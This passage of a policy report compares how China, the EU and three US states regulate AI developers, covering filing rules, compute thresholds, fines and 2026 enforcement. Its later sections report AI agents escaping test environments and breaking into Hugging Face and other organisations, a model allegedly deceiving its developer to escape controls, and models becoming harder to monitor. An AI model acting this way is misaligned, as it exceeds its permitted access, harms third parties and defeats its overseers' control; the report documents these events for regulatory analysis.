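Not requiring a filing for the release itself shifts the work to the companies that host the model. Suppose a laboratory publishes an open-weight model and ten small firms each want to offer it to the Chinese public. If the laboratory has filed the model and the firms leave it unmodified, they can probably all use local registration. If the laboratory hasn't filed it, each firm may have to complete a national filing, explain training data it never saw and wait for months. The small firms' burden therefore depends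 on whether the laboratory files, and the laboratory has no duty to make compliance easy for them.

This arrangement benefits the regulator, which can order a Chinese hosting company to stop even if the developer is abroad and out of reach. The regulator can't similarly control a person who downloads the weights and runs them at home, and the Measures don't require it to.

### The campaign of 2026

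Enforcement was already increasing in late 2025, according to *China TMT*, an update from the international law firm Bird & Bird. In April 2026 the regulator started a national campaign against what it called disorder in AI applications. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reports the results of the first phase. The first stated target was failure to file or register, followed by weak safety filters, false data planted deliberately for AI models to learn from, and missing labels on AI-generated content.

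By early July the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and software agents. That is almost nine times the 1,586 services and applications that were filed or registered at the end of June. The comparison is a rough guide to how much AI in China operates outside the lists, but it overstates the amount because some of the 14,000 products may have been listed and broken another rule, and one company can run many agents. The regulator did not say how many lacked a filing.

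The second phase concentrated on content, such as false news, sexual or violent material, impersonation and harm to children. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) reports action against more than 2,400 websites and apps by the beginning of September, far fewer than in the first phase. The number of accounts punished rose from 26,000 to 49,000. Missing paperwork was no longer among the stated targets, which is consistent with most enforcement of the filing duty having taken place between April and July.

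朱 and 吕 describe one case from a local inspection in more detail. A company had added question-answering to its product by calling a filed model, and believed that the model developer's filing covered it. The local office disagreed and told the company to complete the procedure and correct the product. The lawyers don't give the company's name, location or size, or say whether it paid a fine. A small firm could easily make this mistake, because it could reasonably think that paying for access to an approved model was the approved way to use it.

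The published cases can be sorted by what they reveal about the target:

| Target | Known size | What the authorities reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over 14,000 AI products in the first phase | Unknown | Action against all of them; removal of some apps |
| Over 2,400 websites and apps in the second phase | Unknown | Warnings, fines, removal or closure for those that refused to correct themselves |
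| Company calling a filed model without registering | Unknown | An order to complete the procedure and correct the product |
| Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek | Large or well funded | Cooperation with the campaign; no penalty |
| Major platforms in Zhejiang | Large | Individual advice on compliance |

The companies that the regulator names in full are all large or well funded, and it credits them with helping. In the first-phase results, it says that Alibaba improved its filtering, Zhipu built a model to review content, and DeepSeek added checks for malicious training data. Zhipu is a start-up, but not a small one. Three days after those results came out, it announced a share sale worth about HK$31 billion, according to Merits & Tree. In the second-phase notice, the regulator gives similar credit to the chatbots of ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, but it replaces most of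 the offending apps' names with asterisks, so that one appears only as "N**t".

These notices can't establish that China punishes small developers and spares large ones. Small firms run most of the products, so they would make up most of those punished even if officials chose their targets at random. A fair comparison needs the share of each group's products that officials punished for equally serious offences, but the regulator doesn't publish this for either group. It also leaves out the size of the fines and, for most products, which rule the operator broke.

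Large firms may also file more reliably, since they have compliance departments and a lot to lose. The press would report an unfiled Tencent chatbot within a day, while an unfiled companion app with 3,000 users might go unnoticed for a year.

Officials also deal with large firms in ways that leave little public record. Zhejiang's office consulted major platforms under a policy of advising each company separately. Guangdong's office called regular meetings with the main platforms and told the operators of several apps directly what to correct. During the first phase, it also used formal summonses, in which officials call in a company's managers to criticise them and demand changes. The notices omit what officials demanded at these meetings and which companies attended. Officials may have privately told a large firm to withdraw a feature, which could cost it more than any fine in the published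 cases, or they may have given it a gentle warning that a small firm would never have received.

The clearest difference in treatment is that some large companies now help enforce the rules against others. During the first phase, Huawei began checking AI filings and labels in the review that apps must pass to enter its store. According to the second-phase notice, Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo screen developers before admitting them and retest apps already on sale. A developer without the right filing number can lose access to customers without any official opening a case, and the store's refusal might not appear in the regulator's totals.

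These four companies also offer their own AI services, and all four were among the seven phone filings of July 2026. They therefore check the papers of developers whose products may compete with theirs. The notices contain no sign that any of them has abused this position. But a developer rejected by a store has to persuade a competitor that its papers are in order, and a small developer has less bargaining power than a company whose app the store's customers expect to find.

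## Which developers does the EU AI Act reach, and whom has the AI Office pursued?

The EU AI Act regulates models as well as the services companies build with them, so it can reach an open-weight release that China's filing rules might miss. It also lets developers launch a model without waiting for official approval. Its duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, began in August 2025. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission (the EU's executive), gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026.

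The duties fall on any company that puts such a model on the EU market, even one with no office there, according to Article 2 in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). EU lawyers call this company the model's provider. The Next Web, a technology news site, adds that a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

### Two compute thresholds

The lower threshold is 10^23 operations to train a model. The European Commission's 2025 press release *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* describes a general-purpose model as one that exceeds this threshold and can generate language. The law firm Steptoe notes that the Commission's guidelines also include models that turn text into images or video.

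The compute threshold is low. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, a model with one billion parameters passes it after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about seven times the threshold, and many small laboratories can do that. The threshold is only indicative, because the AI Office did not think it feasible to list every ability that makes a model general.

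All providers above this level must document the model and share information with authorities and with companies that build on it. They must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Most of this is a fixed cost, and providers with low revenue are not exempt.

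The higher threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the California and New York laws. Above it, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which covers large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The provider then has to evaluate the model, reduce these risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The earlier example model, with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, took 6 × 10^24 operations, so its provider would have only the basic duties. Training it on twice as much text would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and the additional duties would then apply.

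A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets this condition or the provider expects that it will. Since developers book computing capacity in advance, the AI Office wants them to estimate the total before a large training run starts. According to Steptoe, the provider can then argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties continue to apply.

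The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. A developer that trains a very capable model with little compute therefore can't count on staying in the lower tier.

Notification is a form of registration, not licensing. Many large developers have also signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that helps them demonstrate compliance. Signatories send the AI Office a safety report before they release a model with systemic risk, but they don't need its approval.

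A developer can launch a model unless the Commission acts in time to stop it. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can order urgent interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage and an initial finding that the provider has broken the Act.

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, providers generally have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. A newcomer's first model has no such grace period. This formally favours established developers, though probably not by much, because they replace their leading models so often.

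### Companies that modify models, and open-source releases

Small firms that adapt somebody else's model mostly fall outside both tiers. A company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the AI Office asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

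The hypothetical insurance-claims firm used 10^21 operations to fine-tune a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train. It would have to use more than 40,000 times as much (4 × 10^25) to count as a provider. China has published no comparable figure.

The test uses a share of the original compute, so it is stricter for models trained with less. A company that modifies a model trained with 3 × 10^23 operations becomes a provider if it uses just over 10^23. A company could use 3 × 10^25 operations to make the larger model more capable and still count as a modifier, although training a new model with that much compute would put it in the top tier. The one-third figure is only a guide, so the AI Office could still decide that such a change was significant.

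Open-source developers get a partial exemption. They don't have to draw up technical documentation for authorities and downstream companies or appoint an EU representative, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training content. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so developers of the most capable open-weight models have the same duties as developers of closed ones.

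According to Steptoe, the exemption requires a licence that lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the model freely, and the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and instructions for use. The developer also can't charge for the model, even indirectly through "dual licensing", where researchers pay nothing and companies buy a commercial licence. That condition is harder for a start-up with one product to meet than for an incumbent that can give a model away and earn its money from advertising or cloud computing.

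The four invented developers would have the following duties. The table treats a dollar as a euro and uses the fine formula explained below.

| Developer | Duties as a model provider | Highest possible fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large incumbent | Both tiers | €600 million |
| Well-funded laboratory | Both tiers on release; notification before then | €15 million |
| Small fine-tuning firm | None | None |
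| Open-weight developer abroad | Both tiers, with no open-source exemption | €15 million |

The Act covers the laboratory even though it has no revenue, whereas the invented $500 million revenue threshold would have exempted it. The Act also covers the open-weight developer, but that developer still has no office or assets within the Commission's reach.

### High-risk systems and the relief for small firms

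A separate part of the Act regulates AI systems (finished products and services) by their use, regardless of how much compute went into them. Providers must enter "high-risk" systems in an EU database. For example, a tool that sets the price of health insurance is high-risk, while one that only processes claims probably isn't. A small firm is most likely to have to register something under this part of the Act.

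These rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties to December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as law enforcement and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. It also postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so there should be little to register before December 2027, even though the Act's registration article was not postponed.

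The Omnibus also removed two items from the registration form for systems that belong to one of the sensitive areas but that the provider judges to pose no significant risk. Providers still have to register these systems.

Registration doesn't require anyone's approval, but some high-risk systems also need a certificate from an independent assessment body before sale. Among the listed sensitive uses, this requirement currently applies only to biometric systems. A required certificate works like a licence. The Omnibus made the AI Office responsible for these assessments for systems it supervises, and the provider pays the fees.

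In *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), ACT, a trade association for small developers, describes the high-risk duties as disproportionate for its members and welcomes several of the Omnibus's changes. The Omnibus extended help for small and medium-sized companies to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and up to €150 million in turnover. Both groups can now submit simplified technical documentation, which assessment bodies must accept, and both get priority in the AI Office's sandbox, where companies test products under supervision. All small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises can now use a simpler quality management system, previously an option only for the very smallest firms.

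Size here mainly means staff and turnover. Under the EU's standard definition, a small or medium-sized company has at most 249 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. The invented laboratory, with $3 billion in the bank and no revenue, would qualify if it employed 200 people and no larger company controlled it.

However, this relief applies almost entirely to AI systems. The Omnibus did not reduce the documentation, copyright or safety duties of small companies that train general-purpose models.

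It did strengthen the position of small firms that depend on a supplier. If a firm turns another company's AI system into a high-risk product, the original provider has to share documentation, explain known limitations and give technical access. A provider that refuses now risks a fine. But the original provider has no such duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A large supplier can do that with a sentence in its terms of use, and the small firm then has to find another supplier or complete the paperwork without help.

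### The fine formula

The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*, its online version of the amended text. With T for turnover,

maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × T and €15 million

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million (€15 million / 0.03). Above that, the maximum is 3% of turnover. Below it, the maximum stays at €15 million, so it is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies.

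The Act sets a lower cap on fines for small companies, but it doesn't seem to cover model providers. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces Article 99, which sets the fines for AI systems. It caps fines on small and medium-sized companies at the lower of the two amounts, but only for fines "referred to in this Article". Article 101, which covers models, has no such provision. The Omnibus extended Article 99's lower cap to most fines on small mid-caps but didn't change Article 101. Steptoe writes that small companies get the lower amount in all cases, which conflicts with the wording of the two articles.

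| Yearly turnover | Maximum for a breach by a model provider | As a share of turnover | Maximum for most breaches involving an AI system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €2 million | €15 million | 750% | €60,000 |
| €10 million | €15 million | 150% | €300,000 |
| €100 million, fewer than 750 staff | €15 million | 15% | €3 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | 3% | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | 3% | €600 million |

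A start-up with €10 million in turnover that trains its own model and sells a chatbot based on it could therefore be fined up to €300,000 for a breach in the chatbot and up to €15 million for a breach in the model. It's hard to see why legislators would have wanted this. They may have pictured model providers as large companies, although the threshold of 10^23 operations takes in many small ones.

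These are maximums. The Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and a fine must be proportionate. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce any fine, and it would be very unlikely to uphold a €15 million penalty for a two-person company. Shavell's point about assets also applies, since a company worth €1 million can't lose more than that. The formula probably matters most to companies with between €50 million and €500 million in turnover, which could pay €15 million but would be hurt by it much more than Google.

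Under Article 101, providers that refuse access to a model or don't answer a request for information face the same maximum fine as those that break the main rules, 3% or €15 million. This matters for small companies because a request for information is the enforcement step they are most likely to face. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) instead gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for these two breaches, which doesn't match the text of Article 101.

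### The first requests for information

The AI Office began by asking questions. Its powers escalate from requesting documents to testing a model, ordering the provider to fix or withdraw it, and finally imposing fines. During tests it can demand the weights, the source code and as much access as the provider's own employees have. Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office prefers to start with informal talks with a provider, called "technical compliance dialogues", and to use its formal powers if these don't resolve its concerns.

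The AI Office made its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, had found the Office very cooperative until then. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their safety duties.

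Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* draws on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. It reports that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Separately, more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules.

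Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, also reports more than 30 companies, but as the total for all the requests, and says they are in the United States, Europe and Asia. The two accounts are consistent if the companies that received safety questions were also among the 30, as Mätzler's description suggests.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had sent its copyright questions to developers that had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered its informal questions. She said some providers received no safety request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months.

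A company with a policy team in Brussels is more likely to have had those conversations, so small firms could receive more of the formal letters under this way of choosing. But the evidence for that is weak. Euractiv previously found that many AI laboratories published only cursory summaries or none, and some of those laboratories may be large.

The Code of Practice could have a similar effect. Christoph reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, companies that sign get more trust, while those that don't can expect more requests and have to give more detail. A small developer may not have the staff to take on the Code's commitments. But Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral had signed by May 2026, and the best-known company that had not was Meta, a large developer.

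The Commission did not publish the list of recipients, and Virkkunen declined to name them. When Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral, none replied immediately. No small company or open-weight start-up has been publicly identified as a recipient. Thirty is well above the number of companies that compete to build the most capable models, so the Commission very likely wrote to some smaller ones. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but that list would not show who received a letter.

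According to Euractiv, a company that doesn't answer a request can expect a second one, and may be fined if it ignores that too. A small firm that misses the first request therefore gets another chance to respond. By late November, no fine against a model provider had become public.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the research exemption

OpenAI and Anthropic, the only two companies publicly linked to the requests, are both large incumbents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into three other organisations during tests. Foo reported on July 31, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the Commission was already talking to both companies.

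dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a German news agency report, reported on October 9 that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The broadcaster Euronews followed on October 14. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes the Euronews report, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. The requests reported in October may have been the August letters and not a new set, since Virkkunen listed the same topics (security, outside evaluation and monitoring) that month when she described the first requests.

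In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report in which a Commission spokesperson described the questions. They covered how many incidents had taken place, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

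The Act may not cover these incidents. Its rules exclude research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think this exemption puts the tests beyond the Commission's reach.

The exemption only covers the period before release, so it would be a weak defence for any model that was already on sale when the company tested it. It also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents entered the systems of real organisations. The companies could answer that they had set up closed tests, and that an accidental escape isn't a real-world test as the legislators meant it.

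The Commission could also cite the Code of Practice, whose signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, commit to tracking and reporting serious incidents over a model's whole life. But the Code is voluntary, so failing to follow it isn't automatically a breach of the Act. If the Commission found a breach, the Court of Justice would probably have to settle the question, which could take years.

A broad reading of the exemption would mostly help the largest developers. They run the most powerful unreleased models, often for months, while a small firm that fine-tunes released models does little that the exemption would cover. The Chinese rules have a similar gap for internal use.

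### What the AI Office can handle

Before August 2026, the Commission could examine companies' models only with their consent. OpenAI offered access to its newest model, while talks with Anthropic had not got that far, according to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*. The Commission sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June, The Next Web reports. The Commission can now demand access and fine companies that refuse, but it also needs people who know how to examine the models.

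The AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to a parliamentary answer from Virkkunen cited in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If that unit had handled all the August letters, it would have had about four people for every three recipients, though other staff presumably deal with copyright. Christoph cites a report in which the policy organisation Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Fortune (2026) reported on July 31 that the EU was expanding the Office.

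The Omnibus gave these staff more to do. The AI Office now supervises AI systems whose developer, or another company in its group, also built the underlying model, with exceptions for areas such as regulated products and law enforcement. It also supervises AI that forms part of very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise nearly all other AI systems, including those from most small firms that build on other companies' models.

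A large developer therefore deals mainly with one office in Brussels, while a small firm's treatment will depend more on its own country. The Omnibus cites delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. In some countries, a small firm may go unsupervised for a while because the responsible authority isn't ready.

With so few staff, the AI Office has good reason to concentrate on the best-known companies, whose models affect the most people. The complaints it receives are likely to be mostly about these companies too. One complaint channel lets companies that build on a general-purpose model report its provider, and a popular model has far more such customers than an obscure one.

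However, fining a large American company risks political retaliation. After the EU fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July 2026, President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs, The Next Web reports. The Commission has also moved slowly in comparable cases. Christoph recalls that it soon opened cases against X, TikTok, AliExpress and Meta under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but that these cases produced no fines in the first year.

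In November, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to go beyond requesting information and use all available powers, including fines. According to Uuk, they also warned in their letter that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

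That would matter most for developers that attract little attention. If OpenAI failed to notify the AI Office of a new flagship model, the Office would learn of the launch from the news. A little-known laboratory could train a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, report half that figure and stay in the lower tier until an employee, a customer or the Scientific Panel alerted the Office.

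## Which developers do the California, New York and Illinois laws cover?

The frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois set their threshold at 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's higher threshold. A little-known laboratory whose model took 2 × 10^25 operations to train would have no duties under them. All three laws place most of their duties on developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) came into force in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect on January 1, 2027.

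### How the scope narrowed

California's first attempt, SB 1047, had no revenue test. The version the legislature passed in August 2024 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It also covered anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. The bill required developers to be able to shut their models down and allowed the state to sue them over serious harm.

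No small start-up spent that much on training, but opponents still feared for start-ups, mostly because start-ups build on other developers' models. An amendment limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, but a developer that published its weights could still have faced a lawsuit over what others did with them. If large companies had stopped publishing weights for that reason, the start-ups that adapt them would have suffered. Slater (2026) writes in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that many AI proposals assume one company controls a product's distribution and later use, which is often not true of open-source development.

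Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly out of concern that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could miss smaller, specialised ones that were just as dangerous. In his veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quotes in its analysis of SB 53, he also objected that the bill was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. Newsom then convened a group of experts, who recommended a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), under which developers would explain how they manage risks and the state would gain ways to check.

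SB 53 follows that report. It has no shutdown duty and creates no new liability for harm, and the Assembly committee called it "much narrower than its predecessor". The final law raised the financial threshold from $100 million in earlier drafts to $500 million of revenue. Newsom had vetoed the predecessor a year earlier, partly because it overlooked small developers, but the main duties in SB 53 reach fewer developers than that bill would have.

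New York narrowed its law after the legislature had passed it. The first version defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing. It also covered cheaper models trained on the outputs of a frontier model, a technique called distillation, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing, and the amending bill on the New York State Senate's website replaces the whole article with text that uses California's tests. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) welcomed this as harmonisation that avoids a patchwork of state rules. The amendment also moved laboratories with large computing bills and little revenue into a lower tier, removed the separate rule for distilled models, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

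Illinois kept the same thresholds but added duties, including the first mandatory independent audits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a think-tank comparison of state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest bills failed and the more modest ones became law.

### Who owes what

The main comparisons of these laws are Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), which also covers Illinois. Together with the statutes, they describe three tiers of developers.

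| Duty | Developer above 10^26 operations with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | Yes | Yes, including summaries of its risk assessments | No |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes | No |
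| Send the state a summary of risks from internal use every three months | No | Yes | No |
| File ownership details and share the cost of supervision | No | Yes, in New York and Illinois | No |
| Pay for a yearly independent audit | No | Yes, in Illinois from 2028 | No |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the main duties | None specified in California or New York | $1 million per violation in California; $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, in New York and Illinois | None |

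Developers in the middle tier have little paperwork. The basic transparency report gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, and its intended and restricted uses. Most developers already publish nearly all of this. Incident reports are more demanding because they are due within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, or within 24 hours in all three states if people are in imminent danger.

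However, the middle tier has duties without matching penalties. The penalty clause in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* applies when "a large frontier developer" fails to publish a document, report an incident or follow its own framework. Gluck describes California's clause in the same way. A smaller frontier developer that fails to publish its transparency report breaks the law, but the attorney general can't fine it under these clauses.

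The penalties for large developers are small too. A $1 million fine is 0.005% of the hypothetical incumbent's $20 billion in revenue, whereas the EU could fine the same company up to 3%, or $600 million. By Becker's reasoning, the company wouldn't spend $2 million to comply with a duty even if it were sure to be fined $1 million for ignoring it. Several violations at once, or the publicity of a lawsuit, might make compliance worthwhile.

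The framework and the quarterly summaries cover models that a company uses only internally, which partly fills a gap in the Chinese and European rules. A large developer that keeps a powerful model for its own research has to describe how it manages the risk, but a laboratory in the middle tier doesn't.

The laws may still affect small companies outside all the tiers. In *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*, a note on the earlier text, the law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman expects most New York businesses to feel the effects only indirectly, when customers and suppliers ask more questions about risk.

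### The hard cases

The invented laboratory, with a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations but no revenue, belongs to the middle tier. The laws use revenue from the preceding year, so if the laboratory began selling access in February 2027 and earned $2 billion in revenue by December, it would become a large frontier developer only in January 2028. It could serve millions of customers for most of a year without having to publish a safety framework.

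Open-weight developers get no special exemption. Gluck's summary defines "deploy" as making a model available to others for use, modification and copying, which fits a free download. The hypothetical open-weight developer, at 1.2 × 10^26 operations and $80 million in revenue, would have to produce a transparency report and incident reports. It might struggle to report incidents because it can't see what happens on other people's computers.

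Companies that modify an open-weight model may be exempt even when the result is a frontier model. The definition of a frontier model counts the operations used in the original training and all later modifications. But a frontier developer, in KPMG's wording, is someone who has used or intends to use the threshold amount of computing power on the model. The insurance-claims firm, with its 10^21 operations, is therefore exempt. On a plain reading, so is a company that adds 9 × 10^25 operations to the open-weight model, even though the resulting model would be well above the threshold. In the EU, adding 4 × 10^25 operations would normally make that company the provider of a new model.

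The two comparisons disagree about how California's SB 53 applies to foreign developers. Gluck finds no territorial limit in it, whereas KPMG reads all three laws as applying to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly within the state. The difference hardly matters for a model that Californians can download. Alibaba's group revenue is far above $500 million, so it would be a large frontier developer if it trained one model with more than 10^26 operations.

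New York exempts accredited colleges and universities doing academic research, as well as the state's Empire AI research consortium. California and Illinois have no such exemption. A university that trained a frontier model would be a frontier developer under their laws, and a big one might count as "large" if tuition, grants and hospital income count as revenue. This is hypothetical for now, because training at this scale is far beyond normal university budgets.

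A subsidiary can't stay below the revenue threshold just because its own revenue is low, since the laws also count the revenue of its affiliates. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* defines an affiliate as anyone who controls, is controlled by or is under common control with the developer, directly or through intermediaries. A laboratory with $20 million in sales therefore counts as large if a supermarket chain with $5 billion in sales controls it. But a technology company that holds a minority stake in a laboratory and supplies its computers may not control it. In that case the investor's revenue wouldn't count, and a laboratory with a large company's backing could have only the duties of a small developer.

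The first version of New York's law, also on the New York State Senate's website, passed the duties to any buyer that acquired all the rights to a model. The definition that replaced it depends on who trained the model, so a company that bought a finished model might not count as its developer.

### New York's register of large developers

New York requires large frontier developers to register, though KPMG's table shows that duty only for Illinois. Section 1428 of the law bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless they have a current disclosure statement and have paid their share of the cost of administering the law ("pro rata shares" in the text on the New York State Senate's site). The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. Developers must renew it every two years and whenever ownership or other important details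 change. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that registration opened on November 10, with a deadline of January 1.

The ban on operating without a statement creates a register rather than a licensing regime. The office in charge receives information about the company but does not judge the model, and nothing in Gluck's account of the section lets it refuse a complete statement. A bill to extend the law could go beyond registration. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal that would require developers to have audits by state-licensed auditors and might let regulators limit their computing power.

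A developer that fails to register faces fines of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus the unpaid charges. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a full year of fines would be about 0.07% of revenue.

The charges could matter more, particularly for companies just above the revenue threshold. If supervision cost $10 million a year and five companies split it equally, each would pay $2 million, which is 0.4% of revenue for a developer with $510 million and 0.01% for one with $20 billion. If the office charged companies in proportion to revenue instead, all would pay the same percentage. Under either method, every developer that fails to register increases the others' share.

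Governor Hochul announced the first full-time employee of New York's new AI oversight office on September 21, seven weeks before registration opened (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Attorney General Letitia James set up a separate unit in November to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). With few companies to watch, even a small staff could look at each of them closely.

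### Enforcement so far

California's law, SB 53, was the only one of the three in force during 2026. Several leading developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had voluntary safety frameworks before the law existed, and Anthropic published a framework written for SB 53 in December 2025. A newcomer that passes both thresholds would have to write its framework from scratch. AEI supports this kind of compulsory transparency because it holds developers to their safety commitments.

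Developers write their own frameworks, so a developer that makes precise promises is easier to catch breaking them than one that makes vague promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

The largest state case so far relies on older laws. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) lists the Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code section 17200 and following) and the public nuisance statute (Civil Code section 3494), but not SB 53. However, the Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful" business practices,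 which allows the state to base a claim on a breach of another statute, possibly SB 53.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. He also accuses the company of breaking its internal policies and of answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

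SB 53 might have been an awkward basis for the case. The incidents it requires developers to report mostly involve death, injury, loss of property or a catastrophe, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. The agents' access to five customer datasets at Hugging Face may not qualify. A model deceiving its developer to escape its controls can also count if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, which seems closer to what happened. Gluck lists only civil penalties as a remedy under SB 53. Under the older laws, Bonta can ask a court to order OpenAI to change its testing and give up profits.

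He seeks fines of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the fines would total $400,000. They would be far higher if it counted every customer whom OpenAI had misled about safety. The court orders probably matter more to the company than the fines.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, also under general law. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims of deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The case concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, including minors, not escaped agents.

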